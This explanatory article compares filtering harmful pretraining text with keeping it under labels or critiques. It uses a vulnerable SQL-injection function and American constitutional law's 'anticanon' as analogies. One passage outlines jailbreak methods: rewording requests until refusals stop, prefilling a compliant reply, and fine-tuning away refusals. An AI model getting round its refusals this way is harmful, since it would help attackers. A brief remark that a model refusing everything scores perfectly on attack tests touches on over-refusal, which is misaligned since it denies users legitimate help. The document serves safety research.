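# Training on condemned examples with critique versus filtering them out

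## The choice between removing bad text and explaining it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from a training corpus that developers collect mostly from the web, which contains insults, false medical advice and faulty code. Developers can delete such text before training begins, and Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that most leading laboratories do some of this as part of their safety work. The alternative is to keep the text, or at least its subject, and mark it as bad or explain why it is bad. Researchers disagree about which policy better teaches a model norms, meaning rules about what it should and should not produce.

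A short function in the programming language Python makes the options concrete. It looks up a user in a database:

```
def find_user(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function works for ordinary names, but it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types database code instead of a name may get the database to run that code and return other people's records. Programmers call this an SQL injection, after the language the command is written in. A developer who finds the function in a training corpus has six ways to treat it.

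| Treatment | What the model then trains on |
|---|---|
| Keep it raw | The function as it stands |
| Filtering | Nothing, or the rest of the document without the function |
| Label | The function with a short tag such as "Unsafe" |
| Warning | A statement that nobody should use this code, then the function |
| Critique | The function, then an explanation of how a visitor's text can run as a command and how to prevent it |
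| Rewriting | A new passage about SQL injection that explains the danger and replaces the function |

Labels, warnings and critiques all turn the function into a condemned example, which is training text that shows what not to do. Filtering and rewriting remove the original words.

Teams carry out these treatments in different ways. Rathi and Radford filter single words and word fragments as well as whole documents. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had a language model rewrite harmful web pages. A page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, left the text unchanged but inserted the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every passage of up to about a hundred words. Developers can also combine treatments.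 *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses rewritten pages, refusals of harmful requests and warning tags in one curriculum and varies when in training they are introduced.

### The stages of training

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. All later steps operate on them, and developers measure the size of each training stage in tokens.

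Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. The most fully documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining. Midtraining follows, on a much smaller and more selective mixture. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, with some example instructions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar proportions for another fully open model, with 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 100 billion for midtraining. Both models were also trained further on long documents. The term "midtraining" is new and has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining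 Distributions* (2025) points out.

At this point the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training is all the work that turns it into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case requests paired with good replies. Many developers then train on pairs of better and worse replies, and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and is updated based on each reply's score. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of pretraining. Fine-tuning can also happen later, when a customer adapts a finished model to their own task.

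The choice partly depends on whether the developer finds the faulty function in pretraining or fine-tuning data. Nobody can read a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, so a classifier has to find the bad text, and another model has to write any critiques. In fine-tuning, people can write critiques by hand, and a few hundred condemned examples may be a noticeable share of the data.

### What the training objective rewards

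Pretraining, midtraining and the usual kind of fine-tuning share one objective, the next-token loss. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, write it in the standard form, which in plain symbols is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all positions. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. Because the formula has no term for whether a token was good, this makes the tokens that came next more probable regardless of their quality.

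Suppose the faulty function sits in a longer file of the same quality, and a developer adds a warning and a critique to the file. The document has 300 tokens: 20 of warning, 200 of bad code and 80 of critique. The loss has one term per token, so two thirds of the terms train the model to produce the bad code, and just over a quarter train it to produce the critique. (These are not exactly shares of the learning, since a token that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing.) Putting the critique at the end of the document does not reduce the training on bad code. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the terms for the code are the same whether or not a critique follows.

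In loss masking, the developer multiplies each token's loss term by 1 or 0, so tokens with a 0 stay in the document but don't count toward the training objective. Masking the first 220 tokens of the example leaves 80 terms, all from the critique. The model still reads the code, because it predicts each critique token from the code and the warning before it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) built a pretraining method on this idea in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. According to them, the model's internal representation of a masked token changes only in ways that help predict the unmasked tokens after it. They also tried a harsher variant, which replaces the 0 with a penalty that grows as the model gives the bad token more probability. Rathi and Radford compared masking to swapping the unwanted tokens for a placeholder, which keeps the model from seeing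 the bad text at all but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

Masking is routine in fine-tuning but unusual in pretraining. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early comparison of open fine-tuning datasets, describes the convention, which gives tokens in the assistant's replies a loss weight of 1 and all other tokens a weight of 0. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is because an assistant has to answer questions and doesn't need to predict them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) instead proposes intermediate weights for both prompt and reply.

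Masking the user's message can help or hurt training on condemned examples, depending on whether the bad text is in that message or in the assistant's reply. If the user pastes in the code and the assistant criticises it, the mask covers the code and the model trains only on the critique. If the user's message contains the warning and the assistant's reply contains the code followed by the critique, the mask removes only the warning. The code then accounts for 200 of the 280 remaining loss terms, or 71%, which is a larger share than without the mask.

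The 200 loss terms for the bad code sum to −log p(bad code | warning), so lowering them raises the probability of the bad code after the warning, however the warning is worded. Developers care about the probability of bad code after an ordinary request with no warning, which no term in this document measures. The same weights produce both probabilities, but the loss does not determine how much a change in one affects the other. The model may become more likely to write such code only after a warning, or it may become more likely to write it anywhere. If the warning is not masked from the loss, the model also learns to write warnings, and after writing one it is likely to continue with the bad code.

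Only experiments can decide between these outcomes, and so far the results are mixed. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found that warnings around vulnerable code gave almost no protection, whereas Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, made an unwanted behaviour less common by explicitly requesting it in the training prompts. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that behaviour suppressed this way returns fairly easily under prompts that resemble the training prompts, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate the behaviour with its context.

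### Four meanings of learning a norm

A tester can check in several ways whether a model trained on some version of the faulty function has learned the norm against SQL injection. The tester can show the model unfamiliar code with the same vulnerability and ask whether it is safe, to see whether the model recognises a violation. The tester can also ask for a login page and inspect the result to see whether the model commits a violation, or ask what is wrong with the flawed code, and why, to see whether it can explain one. To find out whether the ability lasts, the tester can repeat any of these tests after the model has trained on something unrelated.

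A model does not necessarily learn these abilities together. In the masked version of the worked example, every remaining term trains the model to predict a critique from code, so it practises recognising and explaining the fault but not writing a safe lookup. Recognition can also be superficial. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes models that could flag vulnerable code but raised many false alarms on repaired versions of it, because they had learned what the bad code looked like and not what caused the vulnerability.

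Studies of condemned examples measure different things under similar names. Wang and colleagues test recognition by checking how well a simple classifier can separate toxic from harmless comments using only the model's internal state. Enkhbayar counts how often a model writes vulnerable code when a request leaves room for it. Maini and colleagues train their finished models on school mathematics problems and then repeat their safety tests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrain models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and check whether the effect on conduct survives post-training. Direct tests of explanation are harder to find, even though critiques consist of explanation.

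The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that a model complies with. Li and colleagues sort the attacks by difficulty. Some are direct requests. Others alter the wording until the model stops refusing, or write the opening of a compliant reply and have the model continue it. The attacks that are hardest to resist fine-tune the model further, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals.

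A person, a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model then judges whether each attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not estimate the same quantity. The rate depends on the requests, the judge and the number of tries. An attack that works on 5% of independent tries will work at least once in fifty tries about 92% of the time, so the same model can score 5% or 92%. Comparisons between rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence, and comparisons between models that one team tested in the same way are much better. Even a well-measured rate covers only what the model does under attack. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect 0%, which is why Maini and colleagues also count refusals of harmless requests.

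### The arguments for each policy

The first argument for filtering is that the training loss rewards a model for predicting the faulty function, whatever text surrounds it, so the model gets practice in producing it unless the function is removed. Rathi and Radford add that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Post-training mostly changes which abilities a model shows, and a disguised request or a little fine-tuning can bring the hidden ones out again. Filtering is also easier for the developer, because it needs a classifier that can spot bad text, while critiques need an author who can correctly explain what is wrong millions of times. Filtering also takes less compute. By the rule of thumb that Cui and colleagues use, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and running a model takes two. A judge as large as the model in training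 would therefore add about a third to the compute if it read every document once, but a filter can use a far smaller model.

Those who would keep the text answer that a model must know something about a harm to refuse it. A model that reviews code for SQL injections must have learned what one looks like, and Wang and colleagues argue that deletion leaves models poorly equipped for risky inputs in use. Filters also remove useful knowledge, such as the history behind that lynching postcard. Deletion doesn't guarantee ignorance either, because models can combine harmless facts into harmful knowledge. Li and colleagues give the example of a text stating that a drug leads to heart failure. Patients need to know this, but a poisoner could use the same fact to choose a drug. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further, proposing that more toxic text in pretraining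 might make toxicity easier to control afterwards. The argument for critiques in particular is that a reason applies to more cases than an example does. A model that has learned why a visitor's text must never run as a database command has some chance of applying the point to other kinds of command. American lawyers teach the anticanon, the court decisions they cite as examples of how not to decide, on a similar principle.

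## Condemned cases in American constitutional law

Lawyers had to decide what to do with condemned texts long before AI developers did. American judges normally follow earlier decisions as precedents. When the Supreme Court rejects one of its own decisions, lawyers can stop reading it, and many such decisions fade from use. A few remain in use as examples of how not to decide a case. Professors assign them, judges cite them, and nominees to the Court denounce them.

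The main study of this practice is *The Anticanon* (2011), by Columbia law professor Jamal Greene. Greene defines the constitutional canon as the set of decisions that everyone arguing about the Constitution must assume to be correct. The standard example is Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 decision against segregated public schools. The anticanon is the set of cases whose central propositions every legitimate decision must refute.

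Greene builds on work by Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson, who describe anticanonical cases as ones that any serious constitutional theory must show to be wrong. They also divide the canon by audience into the texts that students need, the texts that scholars use to test theories, and the texts that citizens should know. Greene finds that these three lists, which differ for the canon, are nearly the same for the anticanon. Richard Primus used "anticanon" differently, to mean the texts whose arguments canonical opinions rejected.

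Nothing in the legal system forces lawyers to remember these cases. Greene observes that nobody can reasonably rely on them, and that the law might be no different if everyone stopped citing them. Yet he thinks a professor who ignored them would come close to malpractice. The profession could have filtered these decisions out, as a developer might filter training data, but it kept them with a critique attached.

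### The four cases

In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857), an enslaved man sued for his freedom because a former master had taken him to live in Illinois and in a federal territory, both of which banned slavery. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that no black American could be a citizen with the right to bring such a suit in federal court. He added that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law.

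In Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), the Court upheld a Louisiana law that required railways to provide "equal" but separate coaches for white and black passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that the Constitution is "color-blind".

In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. The majority held that the law violated a freedom to make contracts, which they found in the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote a three-paragraph dissent that became more famous than the majority opinion.

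In Korematsu v. United States (1944), the Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had disobeyed a wartime military order excluding people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast.

### The evidence for a list of four

To show that the profession shares one short list, Greene looked at several records of what lawyers condemn. In August 2011 he searched a legal database and found 71 law review articles that used "anticanon", "antiprecedent" or a related word for legal texts. Together, the articles named fifteen cases. He and a research assistant then read transcripts of 32 Supreme Court confirmation hearings, going back to 1939, and noted each time a nominee called an earlier decision wrong. They also went through ten casebooks, collections of excerpted decisions that American law students use as textbooks, to see which cases each one covered in detail.

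| Case | Authors who call it anticanonical | Successful nominees who disavowed it | Casebooks that cover it in detail (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lochner | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| Plessy | 19 | 6 | 10 |
| Dred Scott | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| Korematsu | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Bradwell v. Illinois (1873) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dennis v. United States (1951) | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Prigg v. Pennsylvania (1842) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last three rows are cases that critics could have chosen but mostly did not. Bradwell allowed a state to bar women from practising law, Dennis upheld a conviction for advocating the overthrow of the government, and Prigg protected slave catchers. The confirmation hearings are good evidence because nominees have a strong reason not to criticise a decision that a senator might admire. Robert Bork criticised the reasoning of seven decisions at his 1987 hearing, including some that Greene places in the canon,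 and the Senate rejected him.

Greene also counted how often Supreme Court opinions cited each case with approval or disapproval. For Dred Scott, Plessy and Lochner, disapproving citations far outnumbered approving ones over the previous half century. But justices cited Korematsu mostly with approval, because the Court wrote early in the majority opinion that courts must be especially suspicious of racial classifications, although it then upheld one.

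These counts show which cases lawyers condemn in public, but not whether the condemnation changes what lawyers do. An article defending the anticanon, announced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes it as a constraint on judges, because some decisions are so reviled that a judge who issued a similar one today would lose their reputation.

Korematsu offers a partial test of that claim. The Supreme Court had still not overruled it in 2011, and it was a useful precedent for a government that wanted to detain suspected terrorists without interference from judges. Greene surveyed the published opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel since September 2001, and the main briefs and court opinions in ten detention cases. He found no government lawyer who had publicly relied on Korematsu. When a dissenting judge brought up Korematsu in one of the cases, a judge on the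 other side immediately denied any resemblance.

Lawyers learned to avoid citing Korematsu, but some kept making similar arguments. A 2002 memorandum from the same office asserted that the President alone decides how best to prevail against an enemy. It did not cite Korematsu, which Greene calls perhaps the most direct precedent for the point. Two years later, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that courts should defer to the President on whom to detain. He cited Hirabayashi v. United States (1943), a closely related case that had not become notorious, in which the Court unanimously upheld a curfew for residents of Japanese descent. Language models can fail in the same way as these lawyers, like the ones that learned what vulnerable code looks like without learning what makes it vulnerable.

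### Whether these are the Court's worst decisions

Greene rejects the idea that the four decisions are on the list because they were the Court's worst work. He accepts that all four were wrong, but argues that conventional legal reasoning supported each result at least as well as it supported many decisions that nobody condemns.

Precedent supported Plessy. In Pace v. Alabama (1883), the Court had unanimously upheld a law that punished adultery more severely when one partner was white and the other black, because both partners received the same punishment. The Congress that debated the Fourteenth Amendment sat before segregated public galleries, and most scholars doubt that its members meant to integrate schools. The text of the Louisiana law also required equal coaches. But the majority suggested that black passengers had invented the insult in segregation, which Greene calls absurd.

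Dred Scott contained worse mistakes. Taney claimed that black people could not have been citizens when the Constitution was written, though many free black people were. The Court could have ruled against Scott without these mistakes, because Taney had written six years earlier that the law of a person's home state determined whether he was enslaved, and the Missouri Supreme Court had already decided that Scott was enslaved.

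Critics of Lochner say the judges invented a right that the Constitution does not mention, but the Court had unanimously recognised freedom of contract eight years earlier. In Griswold v. Connecticut (1965), it recognised a right to privacy that the Constitution does not mention either, and lawyers now treat that decision as canonical. Greene adds that the limit on bakers' hours was partly the work of a union whose members resented competition from Italian, French and Jewish immigrants willing to work longer.

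Korematsu is the hardest to defend. The general who ordered the exclusion had argued that the absence of sabotage was a sign that sabotage was coming. But Hirabayashi, the unanimous ruling on the curfew, had already accepted Japanese ancestry as a proxy for danger, so anyone who condemns Korematsu for that reason should condemn Hirabayashi too.

Greene then describes four decisions that he considers at least as bad but that never entered the anticanon. In Prigg, Justice Joseph Story reversed the conviction of a slave catcher who had seized a woman named Margaret Morgan and her children in Pennsylvania and sold them. Morgan's previous owner may have freed her, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, the Supreme Court decides Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, and her children were not fugitives. In Giles v. Harris (1903), a black citizen of Alabama challenged a state constitution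 designed to stop black people from voting. Holmes replied that a court order could not defeat a conspiracy as large as the plaintiff alleged, and that the plaintiff should turn to the political branches. Gong Lum v. Rice (1927) let Mississippi exclude a nine-year-old girl from a white school because she was Chinese. Bowers v. Hardwick (1986) let Georgia make gay sex a crime.

Greene's argument depends mostly on these comparisons. He only needs to show that other decisions are as badly reasoned and as unjust as the four condemned cases, and Prigg and Giles are strong examples of both. His defences of those cases are easier to dispute, since they depend on what counts as legal reasoning. He concedes, for instance, that Taney should have treated the moral horror of his conclusion as proof that he had gone wrong. A lawyer who considers this a legal requirement will find Dred Scott much worse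 reasoned than one who does not.

### How the list formed

The anticanon also took shape after the cases in it were decided. Gerard Magliocca, a legal historian who read Greene's draft, summarised this finding in a blog post, *The Search for Authority*. According to Magliocca (2011), lawyers before the 1960s thought that some cases were wrong, but did not hold any of them up as an example of what not to do. That slightly overstates Greene's evidence, which includes a few early uses. Harlan invoked Dred Scott in his Plessy dissent in 1896, and Justice Hugo Black did so in 1945 in a case about bigamy.

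Those uses were rare, however. Many northerners denounced Dred Scott as soon as Taney announced it, and the Fourteenth Amendment reversed it, but no Supreme Court majority opinion treated it negatively between 1901 and 1957. Noel Dowling's influential casebook omitted it from the first five editions, published from 1937 to 1954. In 1936 a biographer of Taney wrote that the opinion's technique was among the best Taney ever produced. Plessy attracted little notice in 1896, and Brown was the only case before 1961 in which a Justice cited it unfavourably.

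That year Black cited both cases in a dissent about a lawyer's disbarment, to illustrate the danger of letting long-standing practice define constitutional rights. Greene thinks he misread both. Over the following decade Black and Justice William Douglas cited the two decisions repeatedly, now mostly in cases about race. By then the civil rights movement had made racial equality a moral commitment of the wider political culture, which made the old decisions useful as symbols.

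Lochner is prominent partly because Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard professor who later joined the Court, promoted Holmes's memorable dissent in the case for decades. Frankfurter's former students and clerks taught at most of the leading law schools. Through the 1940s the Court cited two similar decisions, Allgeyer v. Louisiana and Coppage v. Kansas, more often than Lochner. But by 1965, when the Court recognised a right to privacy and Douglas had to explain how it differed from the discredited freedom of contract, everyone associated that freedom with Lochner. Magliocca gives the same explanation for Lochner's prominence.

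Greene suspects that shame kept Korematsu out of the anticanon while Black, Douglas and Earl Warren sat on the Court, though he admits that nobody can know. Black had written the majority opinion and Douglas had joined it. Warren, Chief Justice from 1953 to 1969, had supported the internment of Japanese Americans as California's attorney general.

Greene concludes from this history that three features keep a condemned case in use. Lawyers agree that the case is wrong but disagree about why, so Greene calls it "incompletely theorized", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Conventional arguments support the case's result, so a reasonable judge could repeat the mistake. The case has also come to stand for a moral position the country has renounced.

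The point about repeatable mistakes also applies to training data. The faulty database function is worth criticising because it works for ordinary names, and a competent programmer in a hurry might write it. Code that crashed on every input would need no warning. The disagreement about reasons is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to attach a critique.

### One case, several lessons

Harlan's dissent in Plessy contains two ideas. He wrote that the Constitution is color-blind, which suggests that government may never classify people by race. He also wrote that the country has no ruling class of citizens, which suggests that the fault in the railway law was its purpose of keeping black people in a lower caste. (Just before the famous phrase, he predicted that white people would always be the dominant race if they stayed true to their heritage.)

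Both rules condemn segregated railway coaches, but they conflict when a government uses race to help a disadvantaged group. The Court first dealt with that conflict directly in 1978, in a case about medical school admissions. Until then, Justices had cited Harlan's dissent in only four cases. By 2011 they had cited it in 24 more opinions. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in 1980 that a programme reserving public contracts for minority-owned businesses was wrong for the same reason as Plessy. In 2007 the Court struck down a Seattle plan that considered race in assigning pupils to schools, and Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Harlan against the school district. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment would have known the difference between separating the races and bringing them together.

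The argument has continued since Greene wrote. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and both Roberts, writing for the majority, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, invoked Harlan in support of their positions. Plessy also came up in a case that was not about race, Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022). The majority compared Plessy to Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that had established a right to abortion, and treated Brown's rejection of Plessy as a model for overruling Roe. The dissenters answered that Brown had responded to new facts and a new understanding of segregation, and that nothing comparable had happened since Roe.

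Lochner has a similar history. Justice Harry Blackmun opened his majority opinion in Roe by quoting Holmes's dissent to argue that the Constitution can protect a practice even if it shocks many people. Justice William Rehnquist responded that Roe was closer to the Lochner majority, because in both cases judges had substituted their own views for the legislature's.

Judges can agree that an old case was wrong and still disagree about whether a new one repeats its error. In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Court upheld a ban on entry by people from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Sotomayor, dissenting, compared the ruling to Korematsu. Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison and declared that Korematsu had been gravely wrong from the start.

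Labeling Plessy "wrong" in a training set would therefore teach a model very little about how to judge the next case. The label fits the rule against all racial classification and the rule against caste equally well, and the model could learn either one, or neither. A critique could specify which rule to learn, but it would then teach a contested position through an example whose verdict nearly everybody accepts. Testing the model only on segregated railways would not reveal which rule it had learned. A tester would have to ask about something like the Seattle plan, where the two rules give different answers.

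Not every norm has this problem. Programmers largely agree about what is wrong with the faulty database function, and they can demonstrate the flaw by running an attack. People agree much less about what makes a joke demeaning or a political claim misleading, and such material is common in the web text that developers want to filter or explain.

### What the list leaves out

Greene's article drew two replies in the *Harvard Law Review*'s online forum, both about how cases are selected for condemnation. Levinson, in *Is Dred Scott Really the Worst Opinion of All Time?*, argues that Prigg was worse but will probably stay out of the anticanon. According to Legal History Blog's *History and Constitutional Law in the Law Reviews* (2012), his explanation is partly social. Taney was a Maryland slaveholder with few admirers. Story opposed slavery, taught at Harvard Law School and still has a statue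 in its library, and his reputation may have protected his opinion in Prigg. The blog adds that Story wrote the 1841 decision that freed the captives of the slave ship Amistad. Nobody can measure how much the judges' reputations mattered, but a training set would be seriously flawed if an author's status decided which texts were labeled "Unsafe".

Mark Graber, a political scientist and law professor, objects in *Hollow Hopes and Exaggerated Fears* (2011) that lawyers exaggerate what the condemned cases did. He points out that most state laws on working hours survived in the Lochner period, including some very similar to the one the Court struck down. He thinks Plessy mattered less than Congress's failure to protect black voters in the 1890s and the southern conventions that wrote white supremacy into state constitutions. He blames the Civil War mainly on politicians, such as President James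 Buchanan, who tried to impose a pro-slavery constitution on Kansas. Graber therefore wants students to read the decisions of elected officials alongside those of judges. He argues that a lawyer who has studied only judicial disasters may concentrate on getting good language into court opinions and pay too little attention to what happens in practice.

Graber's examples show how a collection of accurate critiques can still mislead. A student could learn correctly what was wrong with each of the four opinions and still have a false idea of how segregation arose in the United States. Developers face the same risk when they gather condemned examples with a classifier that detects slurs or explicit threats. The model would see critiques of crude abuse but not of polite memoranda that put discriminatory policies into effect, because the classifier would not flag those memoranda.

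In a later paper, *(Anti)Canonizing Courts*, Greene (2014) argues that lawyers who call these decisions "wrong the day they were decided" make them look like the misconduct of a few judges. This, he says, hides the political culture that produced the decisions and the social movements that overcame them. He would rather teach the cases as ordinary products of their time. An article republished by the history site Bunk quotes him making this point about Dred Scott. Treating Taney as a villain, he argues, may distract from the possibility that the Constitution itself allowed Scott to lose.

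This argument favors critiques that explain how a trained lawyer could reach Taney's conclusion from accepted premises, because they give readers some chance of noticing when they are doing the same. A critique that says only that Taney was a racist who ignored the Constitution just warns readers about people like him. The drawbacks of the more explanatory critique are that it is harder to write and that it repeats the bad argument in its most persuasive form.

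The short list of four cases survives partly because people on opposing sides can use it, while those who want to change it tend to choose cases that support their wider views. The article announced on The Volokh Conspiracy proposes adding the Chinese Exclusion Case, on immigration, and Euclid v. Ambler Realty and Berman v. Parker, which both upheld government power over private property. The magazine Law & Liberty reports that its panel of scholars considered Roe the second worst majority opinion in the Court's history. It also links Roe to Dred Scott on the ground that both treated some people as less than human, a comparison many lawyers would consider outrageous.

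### Precedents as training data

Some scholars now propose to align AI systems with methods borrowed from courts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares precedent directly to training data. A judge finds a pattern in past cases and extends it to a new one, and a language model does much the same with text. When several patterns fit, both need some further principle to choose between them. This comparison describes precedents that judges follow, but Plessy is one they must reason against. A judge can do this because she already knows the case's reputation, whereas the ordinary training loss does not distinguish Plessy from Brown.

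Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects to letting a private company write the principles that train its models, since those principles involve political choices on behalf of everyone else. He proposes that citizens should help draft them. The objection applies at least as strongly to letting a company choose the condemned examples, because a selection from millions of documents can embody a principle that nobody has stated, which is harder to debate than a published one.

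One large limitation of the legal history as evidence about training is that American law students already believe slavery and segregation were wrong when they first open a casebook. Greene imagines a visitor from another planet who knows how to make American constitutional arguments and which precedents are still good law. He says the visitor could not work out which cases belong to the anticanon without being told. A model early in pretraining is more like this visitor than like a law student. The order of events also suggests that moral consensus explains the anticanon better than the reverse, since lawyers began to use Dred Scott and Plessy as symbols after the consensus against racial exclusion had started to form.

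The editions of Dowling's casebook from 1937 to 1950 omitted both Dred Scott and Plessy, but later students studied both cases at length. No study tested whether the later students reasoned better about race, and too much else changed in those years for a simple comparison to be very informative. AI developers can make a better comparison by training models that differ only in whether the condemned text was removed, kept or rewritten with an explanation.

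## What models lose and gain when harmful text is removed

Filtering is the easiest of these treatments to test this way, and the results depend on what a team deletes. Filtering out abusive text makes models write less abuse, but it also makes them worse at recognising it. Filtering out technical knowledge, such as how to modify viruses, leaves models with fairly little of that knowledge even after later attempts to train them on it.

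### How a filter decides

A typical filter uses a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more harmful. The filter deletes every document that scores above a threshold the developer chooses.

Suppose a developer wants to delete instructions for SQL injection attacks and keep everything else. A classifier might score eight documents like this:

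| Document | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Script for copying a shop's customer records | Yes | 0.97 |
| Forum post on getting past a login page | Yes | 0.88 |
| Security course with a sample attack | No | 0.71 |
| Long thread on web hosting that includes an attack | Yes | 0.42 |
| Bug report on the faulty database function | No | 0.35 |
| News story about a data breach | No | 0.12 |
| Database manual | No | 0.04 |
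| Soup recipe | No | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter deletes the script and the forum post but misses the attack in the hosting thread. A threshold of 0.4 catches all three attacks but also deletes the security course. At 0.1, the filter also deletes the bug report and the news story. The recipe shares no vocabulary with the attacks, so the filter keeps it at every threshold. The harmless text that a strict filter deletes is therefore mostly about the same subject as the attacks, and some of it, like the security course and the bug report, explains what is wrong with the faulty function.

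Engineers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of harmful documents that the filter deletes, and precision, the share of deleted documents that were harmful. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 raises recall from 67% to 100% and reduces precision from 100% to 75%. At 0.1, precision falls to 50%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two measures, is highest here at 0.4. Rathi and Radford chose most of their thresholds by F1, which gives recall and precision equal weight. But a developer worried about biological weapons may accept deleting many more harmless documents than one worried about swearing.

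O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tolerated many false positives. Their filter first looked for 6,178 technical terms related to dangerous biology, then passed any document with at least two of them to a classifier. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which deleted 4.96% of their midtraining documents, whereas a threshold of 0.5 deleted 2.02%. A handful of deleted documents that they picked at random included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

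A classifier that does well on test documents can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents written by a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a written description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on examples, reached 0.94. But when they added the large model as a second step after the small one, the combined filter slightly increased the dangerous knowledge of the model they trained. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

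### Toxic text

Developers have filtered out toxic text (insults, threats, profanity and explicit sexual content) since at least 2019, when Google used a list of banned words to clean the corpus for its T5 model. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the largest early measurement of the effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two public corpora. To filter for toxicity, they used Perspective, a scoring service for online comments, and tried five thresholds on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then fine-tuned and tested each model on a broad set of question-answering tasks.

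| Deletes documents scoring above | Share of text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

These losses are small, and the filters did reduce toxic output. Filtering did more serious damage to the models' ability to recognize toxic text. Longpre and colleagues also gave every model the same fine-tuning to detect hate speech and offensive language. The models pretrained on the most heavily filtered corpora still performed worst, so fine-tuning did not make up for what they had missed in pretraining.

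The team notes that the filtered models may have answered questions less well because they had less text to learn from. Another of their experiments suggests that this is not the whole explanation. When they reversed the filter and deleted the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores, the model answered questions 1.7% better than the unfiltered one, whereas deleting a comparable amount of toxic text had made question answering slightly worse. Reversed filters also produced the best toxicity detection on every dataset.

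Toxic documents were also often well written. In the other corpus, a mixture of 22 sources called the Pile, books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored high on quality. When the team deleted the books, about 7% of the text, toxic output fell by about 6%, but performance also fell by about 1% on toxicity detection and almost 3% on question answering. A novel in which one character abuses another probably teaches a model something about abuse that a list of insults does not, although the study did not isolate this effect.

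Models with 1.5 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and Perspective wrongly flags some neutral text. But in a separate study, Li, Chen and colleagues added posts from the forum 4chan to pretraining instead of deleting toxic text, and they also concluded that exposure helps a model tell toxic text from harmless text.

### People and dialects that filters delete

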